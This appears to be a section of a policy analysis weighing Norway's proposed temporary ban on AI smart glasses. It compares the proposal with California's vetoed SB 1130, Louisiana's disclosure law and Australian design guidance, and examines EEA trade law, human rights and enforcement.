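Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the bill on 30 September. He accepted that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response" (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). But he objected that the bill defined wearable recording devices too broadly and that California already had laws against recording people in private places.

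Newsom warned of "significant confusion and unintended consequences", and his concern about the definition has some merit. The bill covered anything designed to be worn that can record sound or video or send it to another device. It made an exception for "traditional" wireless headphones but not for smartwatches, many of which can record voice memos.

The bill's breadth matters much more for its rule on manufacturers than for its recording offence. A smartwatch owner loses nothing worth protecting if the law forbids her to record strangers in a changing room. But from 2028 the bill would also have required any watch that can record to have a light or sound that people nearby would notice, and it is not obvious that anybody needs that. The legislature could have kept the recording offence broad and limited the rule on signals to devices with a camera. When Sataua asked whether Newsom would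 support a narrower bill, Newsom's office replied that the veto message "speaks for itself".

The second objection is weaker. California already requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it, and the maximum fine for a first offence is $2,500, more than the new offence would have carried. The bill's recording rule therefore overlapped with existing law. But the laws Newsom cited don't require a visible signal or forbid the sale of stickers that hide one. Austin (2026), in *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, reports that the bill would have done both. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, had found "significant gaps in existing privacy protections".

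TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, also opposed the bill, arguing that existing law was enough. Karianne Tung made much the same argument in Norway in July, but it is stronger in California. A man who secretly records his own conversation with a woman may be committing a crime in California if the conversation is confidential, but Section 205 of Norway's Penal Code doesn't cover him. This difference weakens the case for citing Newsom's veto as a reason to rely on existing law in Norway.

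The bill passed the Assembly 57 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 10, more than the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. But overrides are rare in California, and the two-year session ended on 30 November, so supporters now need a new bill.

The veto is also a warning for Norway's ministry, because the widest definition it is considering could cover smartwatches, as California's did. A ban on use would make the problem worse. California's recording rule would have applied to watch owners only when they recorded someone in a private setting, but a ban on using the watch could apply as soon as they entered a park.

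### A duty to tell the other person

Louisiana enacted a law in 2026 that requires people wearing smart glasses to tell the other person when they record or transcribe a direct conversation, with some exceptions. The law allows recording with that disclosure.

In Oslo, the Louisiana rule would cover a situation that Norwegian law doesn't. If the man in the museum asked a guide about the portrait and his glasses transcribed her answer, he would have to tell her, and she could then decide whether to keep talking. The rule would also apply to many pick-up videos, which section 205 doesn't cover, because the men in them usually talk to the women they film.

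The rule does not help the woman on the bench, because she and the man never speak. It also depends on the honesty of people who may have chosen the glasses to record in secret. If the man says nothing, the guide is unlikely to learn of the recording unless the man publishes it.

### Changing the glasses

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has focused on manufacturers. On 31 August it issued guidance proposing clearer signals that the glasses are recording, including a light the wearer can't disable, Thairath Online reported. It also wanted the glasses to blur the faces of people who hadn't consented. Thairath Online describes this as a requirement in one sentence and a proposal in another. Novinky.cz's *Rozmazaný obličej a žádná možnost identifikace. Australané tlačí na výrobce chytrých brýlí*, a Czech report that draws on the Guardian, describes an appeal to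 manufacturers. The guidance is best read as a request, and no Australian law yet requires either feature.

Australian ministers may go further. In August the attorney-general raised possible privacy problems with the glasses, and So (2026), in *Attorney-general flags potential privacy concerns in smart glasses trend*, noted that women and children could be affected disproportionately. SBS News' *Should smart glasses blur your face by default?* (2026) reported that the government was also expected to announce privacy reforms with stronger protections around AI and social media. TechRadar's *Australia could ban smart glasses in government* reported that a ban on the glasses in government was under consideration. Like Norway's proposal, this would ban use, but in far fewer places.

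The proposal for the light adds less than it seems to, because Meta's light already has no off switch. The glasses the man wore to the museum could comply even if he could still cover the light. California's bill had a better test, which was whether a reasonable person nearby would be alerted. A small white light that people overlook in sunshine might fail that test. But somebody has to decide how far away that person stands and how bright the room is, and a manufacturer needs to know this before it builds the frame.

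Blurring faces by default is more promising than a brighter recording light because bystanders would not have to notice the light, understand it or say anything. If a wearer posted a video, strangers would find it much harder to recognise the people in it, and a face search engine would have little facial detail to match. Meta says it already blurs faces in the pictures that wearers send to its assistant, so the technique exists. A software update could probably also add blurring to older glasses, but it could not make their lights brighter.

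Blurring faces is harder when some people agree to be filmed. The man may want to film his daughter in front of the same portrait, with her consent. To show her face and blur the others, the glasses must either recognise her or let him choose which faces to show. Recognising her would mean scanning everyone else in the room too. Letting him choose is simpler, but he could then choose to show the woman on the bench as well. A rule could allow him to reveal only a few faces in each film, which would suit family videos but be too restrictive for filming a school concert.

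Blurring a woman's face doesn't hide her voice, her clothes or the friend beside her, and these may be enough for an acquaintance to recognise her. A pick-up video could still humiliate her if, for example, her colleagues know her coat. The software will also sometimes miss a face, and in an art museum it may well blur the faces in portraits.

Duties on makers also depend on the makers' willingness to comply. Meta sells through ordinary shops and has a reputation to defend, so it would probably comply with a clear rule or withdraw the product. Sellers of cheap spy glasses on foreign websites may do neither. Norway has about a fifth of Australia's population, which makes it a small market to redesign a product for. Meta might leave rather than make a special version, and a design rule would then work much like a ban on sale. Norway would have more influence if it acted with other European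 countries.

Pennsylvania is considering a bill that combines two such duties, requiring visible recording signals and forbidding the devices to identify other people by their biometric data. A state House committee advanced it in October, Sataua reports. The second duty bans a function and would stop the man using the devices to identify the woman, but not to film her.

### How the measures compare

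Only two of these measures would clearly have changed anything for the woman on the bench. Norway's ban on use would have given a guard a reason to step in before the man filmed her, and blurring by default would have hidden her face in the film. The ban depends on someone in the museum recognising the glasses, and it doesn't apply outside the building. Blurring doesn't depend on a guard and would work at the tram stop too, but the man could still film her, and he might find a way to turn the blurring off.

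Lawmakers can combine the approaches, as California's legislature tried to do. A ban on use is quicker to write than a design rule, since it needs a list of places and a definition of the device, while a design rule needs technical standards and time for manufacturers to meet them. A ban on use is therefore a plausible choice for a temporary law, and duties on makers are a better subject for the expert group. A ban on sale would do little during a short temporary period because it works slowly, yet it would deprive new buyers of every use from the first day.

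| Measure | Status | Binds | Acts | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway: ban on use in listed places | Proposal, no bill yet | Wearers | Before recording | Phones, other places, the product itself |
| SV: ban on the glasses, read as a ban on sale | Proposal in draft in August, submission unclear | Sellers | Before purchase | Pairs already sold, tourists' pairs |
| Consumer Council: appeal to opticians | Request without legal force | Nobody | Before purchase | Chains that ignore it, pairs already sold |
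| Hans Anders: halt in the Netherlands and Belgium | Company's own decision | The chain itself | Before purchase | Other shops, pairs already sold |
| California: SB 1130 | Failed bill, vetoed | Wearers, sellers and makers | After recording for wearers, before sale for makers | Filming where people can't expect privacy |
| Louisiana: duty to tell | Law | Wearers | When a recorded conversation takes place | Bystanders outside the conversation |
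| Australia: fixed light and blurred faces | Regulator's guidance, not law | Nobody yet, aimed at makers | During recording | Voices, clothes, makers that ignore it |

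## Whether a temporary ban is justified, lawful and enforceable

Micaelsen wants to restrict AI glasses before his experts have said what the permanent rules should be, so he has to act on incomplete evidence. He said the debate in the meantime could lead to lasting and "possibly permanent" rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Noorwegen kondigt tijdelijk verbod op AI-brillen aan* (2026). Taken together, his remarks and those of other supporters amount to an argument with five premises:

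1. The harm is serious and hard to undo.
2. Current law and the design of the glasses don't prevent it.
3. A ban in selected places would prevent enough of it.
4. Milder measures would not.
5. Waiting for the experts would cost more than acting now.

The argument needs all five. Someone could accept the first four and still prefer to wait.

### Is the harm serious and hard to undo?

A restriction on AI glasses is easier to undo than the spread of a video. This is a good reason for caution, especially in changing rooms, clinics and nurseries, where a single clip can do lasting damage. Once strangers have copied a video of a woman, she can't stop it from spreading, even if Instagram deletes the original. A museum visitor who has to put his glasses in a bag can use them again when he leaves.

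Supporters such as Thorsrud also fear gradual harm to society, and Nilsen cited Inga Strümke's warning that the glasses could be the start of covert surveillance in public. If people come to assume that any stranger may be filming, they may speak and behave more cautiously, and a later law might not change that habit. This is a prediction, however, and similar fears about phone cameras have not stopped Norwegians from sunbathing.

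Nobody has documented much harm from AI glasses in Norway, which weakens the case for a ban in parks more than in changing rooms. A ban in changing rooms would barely inconvenience wearers, and one incident would be enough to justify it. A ban in parks would affect many more people who have done nothing wrong.

Tung's remark in July that "we cannot ban everything we don't like" was an objection about freedom. The economist Nygaard (2026), in *KI-briller og kniver* ("AI glasses and knives"), mocked it as a line people had heard before and accused Labour of copying the right-wing Progress Party to win back voters. This attacks Tung's motives but doesn't answer her objection. The knives in the headline suggest a better answer. Norwegians may buy and own knives, but the Penal Code forbids carrying one in a public place without a respectable purpose, such as work or outdoor life. Norway already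 restricts where people may take a legal object. But a knife can kill someone, so the case for treating a camera the same way has to rest on a different harm.

### Do law and design leave people unprotected?

Tung defended her position more fully in August, in Digi.no's *Vi skal regulere teknologien* (2026). She conceded that moving the camera from the phone to glasses can make recording easier to do and harder for others to notice, and she called this a real privacy problem. But she wanted "technology-neutral" rules that would protect people whether the camera was in glasses, a phone or a spy device.

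This is a sound goal for permanent law, because a woman secretly filmed with a phone deserves the same protection as one secretly filmed with glasses. But Tung was describing rules that the government was still working on. The sunbather at Huk has little protection against an ordinary clip that the man keeps to himself, and those rules won't help her until they are in force.

Meta could reply that design is improving faster than the law, since the company updated its checks on the recording light twice in the summer of 2026. Further updates may well solve some of the problem before the ban starts, but they can't make a small light easy to see on a sunny beach. The second premise is fairly strong, and stronger for recording than for publication, which Norwegian law already restricts.

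### Would a ban in selected places prevent enough?

A ban prevents covert filming only if the filming would have happened in a listed place, the wearer obeys, and he doesn't use his phone instead. To take invented figures, suppose wearers would secretly film strangers 100 times in Oslo during one summer week, 60 of them in listed places. If two-thirds of the wearers in those 60 cases obey the ban, it stops 40 recordings with glasses. If a quarter of those 40 are made with phones instead, the ban prevents 30 of the original 100. Nobody has measured the real figures, but a ban that most people obey could still fail to prevent most of the filming.

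The ban would also tend to prevent the less harmful recordings. A father who films his children and catches a stranger in the background will probably take his glasses off when he sees a sign, but a man who films women to humiliate them online is less likely to comply, because he already cares little about their wishes.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the ban would make it easier for other people to object to being filmed. Today a woman who suspects that someone at the pool is filming her has to accuse him of something she can't prove. Under a ban on wearing the glasses, she could point out that they aren't allowed there, and the staff could ask him to take them off. This would work best in places with staff and a clear entrance, which include most museums and swimming pools but few parks.

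Richard Milne called the Norwegian proposal a test case for broad restrictions on the glasses in the Financial Times (Milne (2026), in *'Pervert' eyewear or innovation?*). It will test whether a government can get such a law through parliament. To find out whether the law works, someone would have to count complaints and incidents before and after it takes effect, preferably also in places it doesn't cover. The government has not announced such an evaluation, and without one the experts could advise on permanent rules with little more evidence than Micaelsen had in October.

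### Would milder measures do the job?

The main alternatives are a ban on face recognition, clearer signals that the glasses are recording, a criminal law against secret filming, and rules that property owners set for their own premises, but each would prevent only part of the harm.

The strongest alternative to a ban is to make secret filming a crime. This would target the act that people object to, cover phones as well, and leave alone people whose prescription smart glasses are switched off. The crime would be hard to detect, however, because the police would have to show that the wearer was recording and not just looking. That difficulty is a reason to ban the glasses altogether in places where a single recording does great damage. To justify a ban in parks, the government would have to explain why catching fewer offenders is worse than restricting everyone who wears the glasses.

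A ban might also influence companies and other countries. In its consultation reply on the AI Act, *Nasjonal implementering av KI-forordningen* (2025), Norway's Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) argued that an explicit ban on remote biometric identification would show companies that the technology was unacceptable in public places in Norway. It also expected such a ban to send a strong signal to EU countries, which have similar freedom to act. A ban on wearing AI glasses could have the same effects, but the Council's example shows that a government can also send that signal by banning one function. Sending a signal would be a poor reason to stop a blind man from wearing his glasses in a shopping centre.

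Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on the place. In schools and museums, house rules already achieve much of what a ban would, and a national law would mostly make those rules uniform. House rules achieve very little on an open beach, but a ban would be hard to enforce there too.

### Does waiting cost more than acting?

SV's complaint that waiting is risky (Digi.no, August) has some force, because sales continue while officials study the matter, and a later ban would restrict more people who already own the glasses. Finn Myrstad of the Consumer Council said in July that since a ban could take a long time, opticians had to take responsibility themselves, just as people expect a toy shop not to sell unsafe products to children (Teknisk Ukeblad).

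His warning about time also applies to Micaelsen's plan. A bill that reaches the Storting in the spring of 2027 will not protect anybody until later that year at the earliest. "Acting now" therefore means acting about a year after the announcement, and the experts could have done a good deal of work by then.

Imposing a ban before the expert group reports could also influence its advice. Teknisk Ukeblad reported in September that the group would assess a ban on AI glasses, and it may be harder to advise against one that is already in force. On the other hand, the ministry will need to write a bill and consult on it after the experts report, so without an interim law the wait for permanent rules could last for years. This is probably the best argument for a temporary ban, but it also means that the ban itself could last for years.

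### What "temporary" would mean

The government has not said when the ban would end, or even whether the law would contain an end date. The choice affects who needs a majority later:

| How the ban ends | If the Storting does nothing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | The ban lapses | A gap before permanent rules start |
| When permanent rules take effect | The ban continues | It lasts for years if those rules are late |
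| No end in the law | The ban continues | It is temporary only in name |

If the ban has a fixed end date, its supporters need a majority to extend it, whereas an open-ended ban stays in force until opponents find a majority to repeal it. This matters to a minority government, which may need different partners for each vote.

When Norway passed its coronavirus act in March 2020, the government wanted emergency powers for six months, but the Storting gave it one month. Ministers therefore had to come back and explain why they still needed the powers. The Storting later extended the act until late May and then let it lapse.

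Nicotine e-cigarettes had a different history, which Norway described in a notification, the European Commission's *Udkast til forskrifter om fortsat forbud mod e-cigaretter mv. med nikotin* (2025). Norway had banned them since 1989 as part of a general ban on new tobacco and nicotine products. When an approval scheme replaced the general ban in 2021, Norway kept the e-cigarette ban in a temporary provision, which was to last until an article of the EU's tobacco directive took effect in the country. The provision was still in place four years later, when the health ministry proposed to make the ban permanent and extend it to e-cigarettes without nicotine. The ministry cited new knowledge about health risks and a worrying rise in use among young people, so inertia was not the only reason for keeping the ban. Still, the case shows that a temporary ban can last for years when its end depends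 on another law.

The ban may start too late to serve its original purpose, which was to protect people while an expert group deliberated. If the Storting's vote slips to the autumn of 2027, the ban might start on 1 January 2028. An expert group that began work in January 2027 and took a year would report at about the same time. Neither date is official. On this schedule, the ban would cover the period between the group's report and the permanent law.

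A two-year limit with one possible extension would suit that purpose. The Storting could vote on the extension after the experts had reported and it knew more about how the ban had worked. If the experts advised against a ban, ministers could let it lapse without needing to win a vote on repeal.

### Why a ban on use can be a trade barrier

According to Teknisk Ukeblad, the Data Protection Authority had not examined as of July whether EEA law allows Norway to ban the glasses, and no Norwegian authority appears to have published an answer since. Article 11 of the EEA Agreement forbids limits on the quantity of imports and all measures with equivalent effect. A ban on sale plainly affects imports. The effect of a ban on wearing the glasses in a museum is less obvious, since shops can still sell them, but two 2009 judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how such a ban could also affect imports.

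Case C-110/05 concerned an Italian rule against towing trailers with motorcycles on the road. Shops could still sell trailers made specially for motorcycles, but the Court reasoned that people have practically no interest in buying a product they may not use. The rule therefore kept such trailers out of the Italian market, even though it didn't mention imports.

The second case, C-142/05, is closer to the Norwegian plan because it concerned where people could use a product. Sweden allowed personal watercraft (jet skis) only on general navigable waterways and on other waters that county authorities had opened to them. Prosecutors charged Percy Mickelsson and Joakim Roos with riding elsewhere. The Court held that such a rule can hinder access to the market if it prevents people from using the product for its intended purpose or greatly restricts that use.

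Norway's ban would allow far more use than either of these rules. People could wear AI glasses at home, in the street and in most offices. But Meta sells them for all-day wear, and people who would have to carry a second pair for the park, the gym and the shopping centre may decide not to buy them. A ban limited to changing rooms and nurseries would hardly affect sales, but one that covered nearly every place where the public gathers might well count as a trade barrier.

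The origin of the glasses matters under EEA law, unlike in the EU cases. The EEA is not a customs union, and its main rules on free movement of goods cover only products that originate in the EEA. Glasses assembled in China might fall outside those rules, while a pair made mostly in Italy could be covered. The ministry would be unwise to rely on this distinction, since the ban would apply to glasses of any origin.

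### Whether Norway could justify the barrier

A trade barrier can still be legal. Italy and Sweden both had acceptable aims, road safety and protection of the environment, and the Court has accepted fundamental rights as a reason to restrict trade in goods. Protecting privacy and children should therefore qualify. Norway would then have to pass a proportionality test, which has two main parts:

- The ban must be suitable, so it has to contribute to its aim in a reasonably consistent way.
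- The ban must be necessary, so no measure that restricts trade less may achieve the aim equally well.

Meta could argue that the ban is inconsistent because it would let a visitor film a museum room with a helmet camera or a phone but not wear glasses whose camera is off. The ministry's best answer is that people can usually see the other devices. It would have more trouble explaining why the ban covers parks but not buses.

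The Italian case helps Norway argue that a ban is necessary. The Court accepted that states may choose general, simple rules that people understand easily and authorities can supervise. It didn't require Italy to allow some combinations of motorcycle and trailer and test each for safety, though Italy could perhaps have done so. By the same reasoning, Norway could defend a ban on wearing the glasses in a changing room, because a rule that depended on whether each camera was running would be very hard to supervise.

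The Swedish case is more of a warning, because the Court accepted the restriction only if the authorities actually opened suitable waters within a reasonable time. A Norwegian ban with a vague list of places and exemptions that the ministry promised to write later could fail for a similar reason. If blind people had to wait a year for the regulation that exempted them, the ban would be stricter during that year than its purpose required.

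Meta's lawyers might also cite the EU's Radio Equipment Directive, which covers the glasses because they connect wirelessly. Article 7 allows a state to add requirements on the use of approved radio equipment only for certain reasons, and privacy isn't one of them. But a broad reading of the article would also threaten rules against using a handheld phone while driving, so a court would probably limit it to radio interference and similar technical matters. The ministry should still address the directive in the bill, particularly if it later considers a ban on sale.

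A ban in clinics, nurseries and changing rooms would probably survive a legal challenge. A ban in parks and shopping centres is much less certain to survive, because the harm there is less severe and the effect on sales is larger. The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Norway follows EEA law, could take the country to the EFTA Court. Someone fined for wearing the glasses could also challenge the ban in a Norwegian court, which could ask the EFTA Court for an opinion.

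### The duty to notify

Before Norway adopts a technical rule on products, it normally has to notify the draft under Directive 2015/1535. Other countries and the European Commission can then comment, and Norway may not adopt the rule during a three-month standstill period.

It isn't entirely clear whether a ban in selected places counts as a technical rule. The directive covers bans on using a product, but the EU Court has read this to mean only bans that leave no more than marginal uses. The directive also covers conditions of use that can significantly influence a product's design or marketing, and a broad ban on AI glasses might do that. Norway would be wise to notify the ban, because the EU Court has held since 1996 that national courts may not apply an unnotified technical rule against private individuals. If Norwegian courts took the same view, a wearer could escape a fine by arguing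 that the ban wasn't notified.

An earlier Norwegian notification shows what the ministry would have to write. On 1 April 2025 Norway notified a proposal to forbid people in motor vehicles from having or using devices and commercial services, including phone apps, that warn drivers of police checks. The standstill ended on 2 July, according to the European Commission's *Vorschlag zur Änderung des norwegischen Gesetzes vom 18. Juni 1965 Nr. 4* (2025). Like the proposed ban on glasses, this proposal would restrict products in certain settings but let people own them elsewhere. The table compares Norway's reasons for it with those it could now give for banning the glasses.

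| Step | Warning devices, 2025 | AI glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Fewer deaths and serious injuries on the roads | Privacy, especially for children |
| Evidence | Speeding is a factor in a third of fatal accidents, alcohol or drugs in more than a fifth | Foreign cases and studies, no Norwegian count |
| Why milder measures fail | Moving checks more often or hiding them isn't enough | Recording lights are easy to miss, and house rules don't cover open places |
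| Limits | Warnings of fixed speed cameras stay legal | Private use and some exemptions, not yet defined |

The accident statistics don't show how many deaths the warning devices cause, so even this notification's evidence did not fully support its ban. But it gave other countries evidence they could check. The evidence row is the weakest for the glasses, and the ministry has time to improve that evidence before spring.

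The transport ministry notified its draft while consulting on it, so the two waiting periods overlapped. It also put forward an alternative that would not ban having an app on one's phone. Micaelsen could do both. If he waited until after the consultation to notify the bill, the standstill could delay it by another three months. The directive has an exception for urgent cases, but it requires serious and unforeseeable circumstances. That would be hard to argue for camera glasses, since the Italian and Irish regulators were already questioning Facebook about its first Ray-Ban model in 2021, as IAPP recalled.

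### Privacy and freedom of expression

A ban must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life, and Article 10 protects freedom of expression, which includes gathering information as well as publishing it. Neither right automatically overrides the other. A state may restrict either if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society.

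Both rights can support limits on the glasses. Biometric Update reported that the Data Protection Authority invoked both against remote biometric identification. A ban could protect the speech of people who would keep quiet if they expected to be filmed, but it would also restrict other people's recording.

The ban would usually restrict recording only slightly, because anyone could still use a phone or an ordinary camera. The restriction becomes more serious when a person has to record in secret. Suppose a woman suspects that staff at a nursing home handle her father roughly. She wears AI glasses on her next visit and films them doing it. Nursing homes would probably count as health institutions, which are on the government's list, so she might be breaking the law to expose abuse.

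In *Haldimann and Others v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated Article 10 by convicting four journalists who used a hidden camera to record an insurance broker giving poor advice. The Court gave weight to the public interest in the subject and to the fact that the broadcast disguised the broker's face and voice. The judgment concerned journalists, so the daughter couldn't rely on it directly, but it suggests that a ban without any exception for exposing wrongdoing would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

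Workplaces raise the same conflict. The IAPP column describes employees, sometimes from trade unions, who secretly record internal meetings or factory floors and then post the recordings or use them as leverage. Some may be exposing real dangers, while others may only want an advantage in a dispute. The Storting could address both by punishing only people who had no good justification, wording it could copy from the Penal Code's rules on secret recordings and shared images. Judges would decide the hard cases afterwards.

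Wearers also have a right to private life, which includes some choice about what they wear. In *S.A.S. v. France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a French ban on covering the face in public, which affected a few women far more deeply than a ban on one type of glasses would affect most wearers. That judgment gives governments a good deal of freedom, but it wouldn't protect a rule that shut blind people out of places they can't use without the glasses. Such a rule might also count as discrimination.

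### Who would notice the glasses

AI glasses are worrying because their cameras are hard to notice, which also makes a ban hard to enforce. If a bather can't tell that a stranger's sunglasses contain a camera, a park attendant probably can't either, unless the attendant comes close and knows what to look for.

Even a well-trained guard could stop mostly the wrong people. At a hypothetical museum, 500 visitors wear glasses in a day, and ten of them wear AI glasses. The guard recognises eight of the ten but also mistakes 5% of the ordinary pairs, about 25, for AI glasses. About three in four of the people the guard stops have therefore done nothing wrong. That share would fall if AI glasses became more common, or if guards learned to look for the camera lens before speaking to anyone.

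This is tolerable if a stop means a polite question at the cloakroom, but much less so if it means a fine or a search. The glasses connect to a phone over Bluetooth, and an app that recognised the signal might help guards, but it would show only that a device was nearby, not who was wearing it.

Compliance will depend more on wearers' willingness to obey than on detection. When Norway banned smoking in restaurants and bars in 2004, it made owners responsible for upholding the rule and had municipalities check on them. That ban worked without constant policing. Other guests help to enforce it because they can see and smell a cigarette, but they will often fail to notice AI glasses. A sign at a park entrance would still persuade most honest wearers to comply, and park managers probably can't expect more than that.

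### What guards and police could do

The government has not said who would enforce the ban. Security guards in Norway have few powers beyond those of other citizens. They can enforce a private owner's house rules by telling a wearer to leave, but they can't demand to look through the wearer's phone. A public park may have no guard, and a municipal employee who noticed the glasses would have to persuade the wearer to comply or call the police.

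The police may order people to stop breaking the law, and they may arrest anyone they catch in the act who refuses to stop, however small the penalty. Someone who kept his AI glasses on after an officer told him to remove them could therefore be taken to a police station. In practice, few officers will drive to a beach to enforce the ban when they have more urgent calls.

Police powers also depend on the maximum penalty. If the ban carried only a fine, an officer could act against someone visibly wearing the glasses but normally could not search their phone for clips on that ground alone. A ban on wearing the glasses would still be enforceable, because the officer wouldn't need to see the clips, but breaches of a ban on recording would be much harder to prove.

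The Storting could raise the maximum penalty to allow searches, but it would be wrong to threaten people with prison for wearing AI glasses in a park when the main aim is to give the police access to their phones. When the police suspect a more serious offence, such as secret filming in a changing room or sexual images of a child, they can rely on existing criminal law.

### The penalty

The government has not announced a penalty or said whether breaking the ban would be a criminal offence. It could leave fines to the police or give a municipality or regulator the power to impose an administrative charge. The Data Protection Authority knows the subject well, but its staff don't patrol public places such as beaches.

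In a strict example from abroad, courts in Philadelphia banned all smart glasses, and people who break the rule could face arrest, according to a news report cited in the G7 data protection authorities' *G7 DPAs compendium of approches on smart glasses* (2026). A courthouse is unusually well suited to such a ban because it can check visitors at the door and has witnesses and jurors to protect, whereas threatening people with arrest at a public beach would seem absurd.

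For most of the places on Norway's list, a suitable penalty would be a warning, then a modest fine for anyone who refuses to take the glasses off or returns wearing them. This would avoid fining tourists who didn't know the rule and people whose ordinary glasses a guard mistook for Meta's. It would do little to deter someone who secretly films a stranger and leaves before anyone notices.
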